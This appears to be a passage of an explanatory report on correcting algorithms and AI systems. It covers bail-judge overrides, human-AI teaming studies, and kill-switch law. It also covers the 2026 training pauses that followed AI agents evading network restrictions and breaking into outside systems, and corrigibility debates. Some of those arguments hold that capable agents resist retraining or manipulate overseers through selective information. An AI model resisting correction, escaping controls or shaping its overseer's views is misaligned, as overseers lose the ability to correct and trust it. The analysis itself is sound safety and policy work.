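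An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher (standard error 0.5) than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had picked the defendants to release at random, though this figure is much less certain than the average gap, with a standard error of 14 points.

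The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and the differences between judges persisted over time. If the first half of a judge's cases predicted a misconduct rate 1 point worse than the algorithm's, her rate in the second half was about 0.7 points worse. Skilled and unskilled judges overrode the tool about equally often, so a court could not identify the skilled ones from their override rates. Years of experience did not predict skill either, although former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

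The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors that court staff had noted. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In terms of the rule above, they treated information with a strength close to 1 as if it were strong.

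Angelova and colleagues also trained a new model to predict the judges' release decisions from the information available to the original algorithm. The better judges outperformed this model, but the weaker judges did worse than it, probably because the model left out their inconsistent use of other information. A developer who retrained a score to copy all the overrides would therefore be copying mostly poor decisions, though the retrained score might still outperform the judges it copied.

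These conclusions depend on misconduct being the right measure. The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers weighted offences by their social cost. Other settings are less clear-cut, but evidence from the US federal supervision system is similar. Officers there can change the risk level that a tool assigns to an offender, and Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues found in *Risk Assessment Overrides* that these changes did not improve prediction.

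### People with a score, people without one, and the score alone

Whether overrides look helpful depends on the comparison. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much results vary), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23.

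The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

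Two tasks from one experiment illustrate this. The AI was 73% accurate on both. People were 81% accurate at identifying birds, and 90% with the AI's help. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to accept all the AI's answers. If the mistakes of people and AI were independent, someone who always knew which to believe would have been right about 95% of the time on birds and 88% on reviews. The potential gain on the reviews was large, but people could not tell which answers to overrule.

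Most of these experiments used set tasks on the researchers' own platforms, and the results varied widely. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. The experiments date from before mid-2023, and AI systems have improved since then, so human overrides probably now reduce accuracy on more tasks.

Recent field trials test whether officials make better decisions when they receive a score. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills randomly assigned the households of 4,681 children in a Colorado county to have a risk score available or not when teams of social workers decided whom to investigate. The score summarised the family's past contact with child welfare but did not include the new allegation, which the workers could see. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower in the group with the score. A broader index of harm was 0.05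 standard deviations lower, a difference only just significant at the 5% level (p = 0.046).

The teams achieved this without investigating more children with high scores. When the teams had the tool, the children they decided not to investigate later had fewer hospital visits suggesting harm, so the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. In their notes, they also mentioned changes in the family's situation more often. Grimon and Mills think the teams could give more attention to the new allegation because the score saved them from piecing together the family's history.

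The researchers could not legally test the algorithm on its own, so they estimated how it would have done if it had chosen the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the teams with the score did slightly better, though the difference was within the margin of error. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence for giving workers a score, but much weaker evidence that their overrides improved on it.

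In Northampton County, supervisors responded differently to a similar tool. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals. Supervisors who had the score directed more services and foster-care placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and reports of maltreatment later fell. Decisions for lower-risk children changed little, and there was no sign that racial disparities had widened.

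Neither trial contradicts the bail study. The trials compared officials who had a score with officials who didn't, whereas Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had a score with the score alone. As in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a score can improve people's decisions even if their overrides make the results worse than those of the score alone.

A score may also have little influence on decisions. In a randomised trial of 9,855 cases in Utah, Imai and colleagues found that judges were far stricter than the tool. Of the defendants the tool would have released without cash bail, judges required bail from about 80% when they did not see its recommendation and about 72% when they did. Whether those departures were mistakes depends on what difference bail would have made for each defendant, which the raw figures do not measure.

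Human discretion can also be worth keeping when an algorithm assigns cases rather than estimating risk. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency that randomly gave analysts case lists drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. Replacing the managers with the algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points.

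### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. It can lead people to act on a false alarm or miss a problem the machine did not flag. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road, according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely too heavily on automated systems.

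Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an experiment in which people used admissions data to predict how well MBA students would do. People who had seen the algorithm err sometimes preferred human judgement even when the evidence clearly showed the algorithm was more accurate. Giving people some control over the algorithm's output reduced the aversion.

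Both tendencies distort the calculation at the start of this section. Someone with automation bias keeps the probability at 0.8 whatever else she learns, as if her own information had a strength of 1. Someone with algorithm aversion ignores the score and starts from even odds, so information with a strength of only 2 lowers the probability to 0.33, instead of the correct 0.67, and she overrules the score.

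Aversion is especially likely with forecasts because even a perfectly calibrated score will often seem wrong. If a caseworker follows five people scored 0.8, there is about a 67% chance that at least one of them will not have the predicted event.

People may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the judges' behaviour changed even when the predicted risk did not. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, for instance because she can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime.

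Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges followed recommendations to detain much more often just before a competitive election, but soon returned to their usual behavior. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the pressure made judges more compliant but not more accurate.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a study of Virginia judges who changed their sentencing when they received a risk tool but later relied on it less. The decline does not necessarily mean they were averse to the tool, because judges may consider more than the risk of reoffending when they sentence. A defendant's youth, for example, can raise the predicted risk and also be a reason for a lighter sentence.

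### Learning to defer

Developers can use a method called learning to defer to train a system to hand over the cases that people handle better, rather than leaving people to decide when to overrule it. They give the system the extra option of handing over a case, and train it on past cases that record both the outcome and what a person decided. The system incurs a penalty for each wrong prediction on a case it keeps and each wrong human decision on a case it hands over. Reducing the total penalty teaches it to keep a case only if its own chance of error is lower than the person's.

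Suppose a caseworker is wrong in 15% of cases of a certain kind, and both types of mistake are equally harmful. If the system gives a probability of 0.95, its prediction will be wrong 5% of the time, so the system decides the case. At 0.8 it would be wrong 20% of the time, so it hands the case to the caseworker, which prevents 5 mistakes in every 100 such cases.

This works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If the system is overconfident and gives 0.95 in cases where it is right only 80% of the time, it will keep those cases and make 20 mistakes per 100, where the caseworker would make 15. Post-training made many chat models overconfident, so a system built on one might hand over too few cases.

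The caseworker's skill also has to stay the same. If her error rate on these cases rises from 15% to 25%, each 100 cases handed over at 0.8 will produce 5 more mistakes than if the system had kept them. The system will keep handing them over until somebody retrains it on her recent decisions. Deferral may cause the decline, because a person who no longer sees routine cases gets less practice, and new staff may never have worked without the system. The Straits Times notes that airlines have long dealt with a similar problem by encouraging pilots to fly by hand from time to time.

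Even with regular retraining, the system receives data on human decisions only for the cases it refers to people, so it cannot learn that people have become better at the cases it decides itself. An agency could collect the missing data by sending a random sample of all cases to both the person and the system, which would take staff time but also give people practice on ordinary cases.

Deciding whom to defer to is also difficult. In the bail study, giving cases to the best tenth of judges might have reduced misconduct, while giving them to the average judge would have increased it. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to show reliably how good each judge was.

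Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided a task in advance, assigning some parts to people and others to AI. On average, the combination did better than either alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be anything from a substantial loss to a large gain.

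## Stop controls in law and the training pauses of 2026

A caseworker can overrule a risk score only if both the software and her agency allow it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires that people be able to overrule systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used to sort job applications, assess creditworthiness or assist courts, and AI safety components in products such as machinery and medical devices.

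### Override and feedback in the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, to design the system so that people can oversee it while in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to choose not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse the output". They must also be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it "in a safe state".

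The last phrase requires more than safe interruptibility does. A warehouse robot that freezes while gripping a heavy box has stopped, but not safely. Although a bank can reverse a loan refusal, no designer can make every action reversible, because nobody can unsend a message that someone has already read.

Article 14 gives people the power to override a system whether or not their overrides improve the results, and in the bail study overrides usually made the results worse. Overseers must also be aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may not prevent it. The better argument for the power to override is that systems malfunction. The child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, for example, showed staff the wrong scores.

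Article 14 does not cover what a system learns from an override. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, comes closer. It requires developers of systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market" to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", which the Act calls feedback loops. Developers must also take measures against any loops that remain.

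The scope of this rule is uncertain. In the example of the hospital that retrained its score on treated patients, the first score was accurate, but the feedback made the second one wrong. A provider could argue that the first score's outputs were not biased, or that software refitted once a year does not "continue to learn". A regulator could reply that the rule exists to prevent this kind of error.

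Neither article applies yet. The duties for uses such as recruitment and credit were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. National Law Review reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, so Article 14 does not require a stop button for training runs. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chat services, Article 93 lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model it has released.

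### The House bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* would let the US government order a company to slow or stop an AI system. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The bill covers a system if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, the company offers it to outsiders, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test excludes a model in its first year on sale, although the Secretary of Homeland Security could change the definitions by rule.

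A covered company would have to be able to stop the system from processing requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down. The Secretary would also consider requiring milder measures, so that the response could match the severity and urgency of the risk. These might include slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

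The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The definition includes sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

The company would carry out the order. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill gives officials no direct access to a developer's servers and creates no universal switch. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (its learned numbers) and operating records, which would let investigators study the fault and let the company restart the model later.

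A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the system's daily revenue for a company that only just met the revenue test.

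The emergency power would sometimes come too late, because the Secretary has to find that an incident has occurred. Strong evidence that one is about to happen would not be enough. If the incident were sabotage of a shutdown instruction, the government would be ordering the company to use a control that had just failed, and the company would need another one, such as cutting off the electricity.

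The bill might not have covered the breach that preceded it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began in an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exception ended when the agent left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and its coverage rules concern systems that outsiders can use.

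On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

### California's order and the British refusal

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. He returned to the idea in an executive order on 18 September 2026. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a group of experts who would recommend changes to state law within two months. Among other proposals, the experts would consider a kill switch for frontier models, the most advanced ones, with an independent organisation continually checking that it works. The order did not itself require companies to install a switch (CBS News, *Newsom order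 forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

The resulting recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, include giving the state the power to order an immediate shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the imminent danger had passed, and investigate afterwards.

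Unlike the House bill, this proposal would allow an order before any incident had occurred. By the rule for choosing a detention threshold, if failing to stop a dangerous model were 99 times as bad as stopping a safe one, officials should act at a probability of 1%. The proposal's standard of "compelling evidence" suggests a much higher probability. But at a threshold of 1%, up to 99 of every 100 shutdowns could be needless, and companies and courts would probably not tolerate that for long.

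The experts also want developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Such demonstrations are useful but limited evidence. If a switch worked in every monthly drill for a year, the results would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, by the formula for trials without failures. A drill on a cooperative model is also weak evidence of whether the switch would work on a model that is trying to avoid being stopped.

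The checks also depend on the auditors' independence. Rif Saurous of the auditing organisation METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters. The experts suggest that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that companies no longer choose their own auditors.

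The recommendations are not binding. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, could limit that legislation because it would stop states from adding new obligations on audits and incident reports, though one of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

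Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported on 14 September that the UK government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The remark in the headline refers to superintelligences "created in the US", which suggests that one of the objections was that a British switch would not stop a system running in another country.

### The case for a mandatory switch

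In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) argues that governments will stop AI systems in an emergency whether or not a law prepares them for it. By his account, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive on 12 June 2026 that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. The government had concluded that the models' safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyber incidents. Lieu objects that officials had to use a trade rule with no defined risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

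This is a good argument for settling the procedure in advance, but a weaker one for new technical controls, because by Lieu's own account the models went offline without a law requiring a switch.

A mandate also addresses companies' incentives. A company that shuts down its model loses revenue and may lose customers to a rival, so it has a reason to wait for more evidence even when the switch is easy to use. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, says that companies' incentives do not favour using a switch even where building one is trivial. A fine of $20 million a day would change those incentives once the government had issued an order, but it would do less to make a company stop early on its own initiative.

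### Hardware, dependent services and attackers

The Indian Express (2026) summarises the technical objections. AI systems cannot be shut down from a single point because they run on thousands of machines in data centres around the world, many with backups that keep them running through a power cut. Power grids and financial systems are closely connected, so an abrupt shutdown could disrupt services far beyond the AI company. A switch could also give attackers a new way in.

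The first objection is strongest when a company no longer controls every copy of its model. Vermeer considers a local cutoff technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and a worldwide one almost impossible. A company that hosts its own model can stop sending requests to it in every data centre, but it cannot do this for a stolen copy or for a model whose weights it has published.

Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggests building the stop control into the chips. Each chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. A system could block an ordinary stop signal, but to keep running under this scheme it would have to forge the message. The Indian Express reports that such changes to chip design could take years.

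A control that shuts down a chip when an expected message doesn't arrive will also shut it down by mistake. Suppose the chip expects one message a minute, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing to arrive. Over the 525,600 minutes in a year, the chance of at least one false shutdown is about 41%. Waiting for three missed messages in a row would almost eliminate accidental shutdowns if the failures were independent, but it would let a dangerous system run for two minutes longer. An attacker who jammed the signal could still shut down every chip that relied on it.

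The House bill partly addresses the objection about dependent services. It directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and its milder measures include moving services to an earlier version. But a backup helps only if the service's operators have kept it working, and an earlier version may have the same fault. Leaving the controls with each company avoids creating a single government switch that attackers could use to disable the whole industry. Each company's controls would still be worth attacking, and someone who seized them could shut down a safe system.

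Some critics object more to the policy than to the engineering. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. He also thinks the government very probably couldn't use the power quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. Timing is a difficulty because the bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident. The California experts recommend that the state cut its reporting period from 15 days to 48 hours, but even that would be slow against software that acts within seconds.

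A company can stop a system that quickly only if it runs the controls itself and its staff have agreed on the rules beforehand. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School tells Hall that a kill switch is a set of actions for stopping, isolating or safely degrading a system, and that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making one work. A legal order is better suited to a danger that lasts for days, or to a company that refuses to act.

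### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

The best-known halts to AI training in 2026 were the companies' own decisions. They came at a time when AI agents in training or testing had repeatedly bypassed their restrictions and reached external computer systems without permission.

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold longer, until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), its later statement about the GPT-6 Astra model. Earlier in August, Reuters had reported that OpenAI was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. That work could presumably restart once it met them.

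OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. After stopping a training run in which an agent had evaded a network restriction, the company said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use includes browsing the web or executing commands. It is unclear whether "with tool-use" limits all three activities or only inference. The Associated Press described the measure as a pause in training the company's latest models.

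OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. News coverage up to 7 October 2026 reported no restart, and it is unclear whether the company has since lifted the pause.

Anthropic's pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August 2026, the company said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. An environment is the setting in which a model practises, such as a simulated computer network. The company could still train models in its other environments. It also halted cybersecurity evaluations that it ran with outside parties.

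In all these cases, the company that wanted to continue training also decided when it was safe to do so. The legal powers described above would have changed little. The EU's Article 14 does not cover development before release, and the House bill requires companies to be able to stop running a model but does not mention stopping its training. The California recommendations go further by calling for independent safety testing during training and a power to limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

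Confidence in new safeguards is also a hard condition to check. If agents had escaped in one of every 10,000 training episodes, OpenAI would need about 30,000 independent episodes without an escape to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen below that. Collecting this evidence means running the model with its tools, which is part of what the company had paused. It could test the safeguards on older models first, but a less capable model might miss a weakness that a newer one would exploit.

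### Why the pauses do not measure an effect on capability

Stopping a training run need not change what the model learns. The company saves the weights and the other numbers the training program needs, then loads them again when it restarts. If the data, settings and random draws are the same, the run continues as it would have without the stop, apart from small rounding differences. The stop happens outside the learning loop, so the model does not learn from it, whereas the warehouse robot learned from its interruptions to stay indoors. A pause can change what a system learns if it learns from live users, because the users and their requests change during the pause.

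The changes a company makes during a pause are more likely to matter. Removing the riskiest environments might weaken the model at certain tasks, tighter network controls might have no effect on learning, and two weeks spent fixing faults in the reward might improve the model. If the company did all three, the finished model's scores would show only their combined effect.

To measure the effect, the company would need a comparison run from the same saved weights, with the same amount of computing power but without the changes. Neither company has published one. After a serious incident, a company would also have good reason not to do this run, because it would mean training a model under the conditions that had just proved unsafe.

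Comparing models before and after the pauses is no substitute, since other work continued. Researchers could go on improving data and methods while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, and the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after that hold ended. The delay would also be hard to see. If a company's scores on some test normally rose by 15 points a year, two weeks without progress would leave its score about 0.6 of a point lower than expected, a difference that ordinary variation between test runs could easily hide.

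## Whether correction raises or limits long-run capability

The training pauses of 2026 produced no measurements of how stopping a system affects its later ability. The other cases offer more evidence, and the table compares all seven.

| Case | What the human does | What the learner does with it | Effect on later performance | Who knew more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted agent | Stops it or takes over for a while | Ignores the stop or counts it as lost reward, depending on the learning rule | None in the long run, or a lasting shortfall | The human about danger (the theory assumes a correct reward) |
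| Off-switch game | Allows or blocks an action | Revises its estimate of what she wants | Improves while her judgement is better than its own; blind obedience holds it to her level | The human at first, later perhaps the machine |
| Robot arms | Steers the arm for a few seconds | Copies her, or uses the takeover as experience, penalty or hint | Copying ends near her level; reinforcement learning can pass it | The human early on, often the arm by the end |
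| Chat models | Picks the better of two answers | Makes similar answers more probable | Fewer bad answers, usually worse calibration and less variety, mixed effects on reasoning | The human on plain faults, less so on flattery |
| Hospital scores | Treats patients with high scores | Mistakes treated patients' outcomes for their untreated risk | Scores too low for patients who need treatment | The doctors, whose treatment the data left out |
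| Judges and caseworkers | Overrule single scores | Usually nothing | Most bail judges did worse than the score; call workers caught many faulty scores | The score on average, the staff during the malfunction |
| Stop controls and pauses | Halt a model or its training | Nothing, unless the company changes the training | Not measured | Companies about the incidents, nobody about the effect on capability |

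Researchers hold four main views about systems more capable than these. The views partly concern different things, since correction can affect how fast a system learns, how well it finally performs, and whether people can still correct it once it reaches that level.

### Information the learner lacks

Researchers who train robots from takeovers think that correction tells the learner something it does not know. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe it as information about where the robot fails and how it might improve. They claim that corrections used only to guide exploration speed up training without lowering final performance, but they do not claim that correction raises the best performance a robot could reach. Luo and colleagues, who developed RLIF, add that reinforcement learning can still find the best policy under a poor supervisor with enough further experience.

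A learner that explored forever would in theory end up in the same place without human help, but in practice help can determine whether it gets there at all. Suppose a robot arm has to make 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time, and earns a reward only at the end. Choosing at random, it would succeed about once in 1.1 trillion attempts, which would take roughly 350,000 years at ten seconds an attempt. If a person takes over for the first 15 choices, the arm has to guess only the last five, so it succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts, or every three hours, and then has a success to learn from. Luo and colleagues' later experiments with HIL-SERL are consistent with this, since the arm failed at all three tasks when it had neither demonstrations nor corrections.

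### Human knowledge as a ceiling

Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) draws a less favourable conclusion about human input from 70 years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech and vision. Sutton argues that researchers kept building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This always helped in the short term, but progress then levelled off, and the built-in knowledge even held it back. The breakthroughs came from search and learning, which can use more computing power as it gets cheaper. Sutton accepts that the two approaches need not conflict, but argues that they do in practice because researchers' time is limited and human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make extra computing power less useful.

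Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "hard" reading of Sutton's bitter lesson, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. Sutton's examples support the soft reading, but none involves a person correcting a program while it learns. Rogers also asks whose knowledge is at issue. This matters for correction because an operator's correction arrives as data, which later data can outweigh, whereas a researcher who designs a speech recogniser around the human vocal tract fixes that knowledge in the program.

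In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an agent's action without seeing its consequences. They argue that an agent trained on such ratings cannot discover strategies the raters undervalue, which usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on its performance. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure what the action led to and can also come from people. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good gives a grounded reward, whereas an expert who judges the recipe does not. By this test, an annotator who picks the more convincing of two pieces of medical advice is prejudging, while an operator who steps in after an arm has stalled is partly reacting to consequences.

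*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its network gives a probability for each move and estimates who will win. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations and usually finds stronger moves than the network would choose alone. Training adjusts the network's probabilities towards the search results and its forecast towards the actual winner, which makes the next search stronger. The program started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days.

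For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero to predict the moves of human experts. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting expert moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard human corner sequences and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the program's strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

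The idea that human data limits performance fits the network that only imitated experts better than it fits AlphaGo Master, an earlier program that used much the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but also used human games and some hand-designed inputs. Master beat leading professionals 60–0, so its human data had not held it to a human level. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 after 40 days of training, compared with Master's 4,858. That gap predicts a win rate of about 87%, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master. But the hand-designed inputs or other differences in training may account for some of the gap. The evidence for a ceiling is therefore strong for pure imitation but much weaker for learning that only starts with human data.

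The rules of Go also define winning exactly, so nobody had to correct the program's measure of success. Most corrections address the difficulty of defining success.

### Correction as an obstacle to the goal

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, are concerned about how a capable system would respond to an attempt to correct it. Suppose a machine's only goal is to sort parcels, and it expects to sort a million of them. If its owners retrain it to sort letters, it will sort none of those parcels, so its present goal gives it a strong reason to avoid retraining. Soares and his co-authors therefore expect nearly all rational agents to have a reason to preserve their preferences, whatever those preferences are.

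Greater capability makes this worse because it gives the system more ways to avoid retraining. On this view, correction need not make a system less capable, but the danger is that as a system becomes more capable, people may lose the ability to correct it.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, set out a possible answer in an interview with Rob Wiblin in October 2025. Earlier proposals gave a machine a useful goal, such as curing cancer, and tried to make it corrigible as well. Harms considers this fragile because the machine would keep finding reasons to resist correction in pursuit of the useful goal. He would make corrigibility the only goal, which he calls Corrigibility as a Singular Target. The machine would have no values of its own and would cure cancer only because its operators asked it to. Nayebi's design also puts deference first but, unlike Harms's, keeps a separate reward for the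 task and relies on weights to stop that reward from overriding deference.

The proposed machine would have no values, so it would serve bad operators as readily as good ones. It would also work in careful, low-impact ways, which might make it slower at some tasks. Harms calls the plan extremely dangerous and would rather slow AI development down. At the time of the interview, essentially no training runs or benchmarks had tested the idea.

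### Correction that makes further correction easier

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks this concern depends on the kind of agent people build. His essay, also called *Corrigibility* (2017), describes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including her preference to keep it under her control. When she presses the off button, it turns off because that is what she wants. It doesn't need the uncertainty of the off-switch game or a compensating reward.

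Such an agent can manage with a rough model of the overseer. It can easily predict that someone who presses an off button wants the machine off, or that she does not want to be lied to. Christiano argues that judging whether a plan would mislead her is simpler than inventing one that would. He also expects the property to persist as capability grows, because a more capable agent should predict her better.

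Christiano also expects small errors in an agent's knowledge of its overseer's preferences to shrink. An agent that knows her preferences only approximately still knows that she would want the approximation improved, so it helps her correct its errors. If it builds other agents, it tries to give them her preferences instead of its own inaccurate version. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, meaning that agents that start close enough to being corrigible tend to become more so. If he is right, correction and capability support each other.

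On Harms's view, however, a superintelligent machine might understand what people want better than they do and still not care, much as people understand that evolution favours having children and use contraception anyway. The ability to predict the overseer is as useful to an agent that wants to evade her as to one that wants to satisfy her. Christiano's argument therefore depends on first getting the agent into the basin. He acknowledges that his reasoning mostly covers situations like those in training, and that learned corrigibility does not by itself protect against failures elsewhere.

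Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper on safe interruptibility, doubts that the overseer would stay in control even if the agent meant well. In *The limits of corrigibility*, he gives the example of a valet who brings family photographs to an ageing billionaire deciding how to divide his estate. The billionaire has no time to look through every album, so the valet can influence the will by choosing which pictures go on top. A ban on lies and threats would not help against a machine that could persuade anyone of anything. Armstrong concludes that one would have to judge the outcome against what the person truly values, and that a machine that knew those values could simply pursue them.

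Christiano answered that one can ask the machine what it is trying to achieve, follow up with related questions and look for inconsistencies. A machine that misleads its overseer would then have to keep an elaborate set of lies consistent, a much more obvious failure than slightly biasing a conversation. Armstrong replied that truthful answers can mislead too. In the same discussion, Christiano agreed that the agent must answer to the user as she is now, even though it may have helped to change her views. The basin of corrigible behaviour can therefore move, and the agent can be fully corrigible at every step while the user ends up somewhere she would not originally have chosen.

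### Knowing how and knowing what for

Asking what the human knows more about resolves much of the disagreement between the first two views. AlphaGo Zero was soon better at winning than any person, and by its third day a professional who overruled its moves would probably have made it play worse. But people usually know best what they want. The cooking robot that had no concept of allergies could have become an excellent cook and still needed someone to tell it to leave out nuts.

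Silver and Sutton suggest that people judge a system's results but not its methods. A user would state a goal, such as getting fitter, and a separate network would turn it into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. Feedback about the user's satisfaction would then adjust that network over time, so a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of independent learning.

Even correction of a system's methods may limit its capability less than has been suggested. A person can often recognise a better answer than any she could write, and RLIF's guarantee relies on the same gap between judgement and skill. A system that learns from ratings can therefore surpass the rater's own ability, and is more likely to get stuck at the limit of what she can recognise as good.

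### A permanent target or a hint that fades

A correction can go on pulling on the learner after it has stopped being useful. Suppose an arm can work at any speed *a*, the best speed is 10, and the person who corrects it works at 6. Training minimises

(a − 10)² + λ(a − 6)²

where λ (lambda) is the weight on imitating her. The best compromise is a = (10 + 6λ)/(1 + λ). With λ at 1, the arm settles at 8, and with λ at 0.1 it settles at about 9.6. More practice does not close the gap, because the arm is already doing what its training rewards. If the designer lets λ fall to zero, the arm reaches 10.

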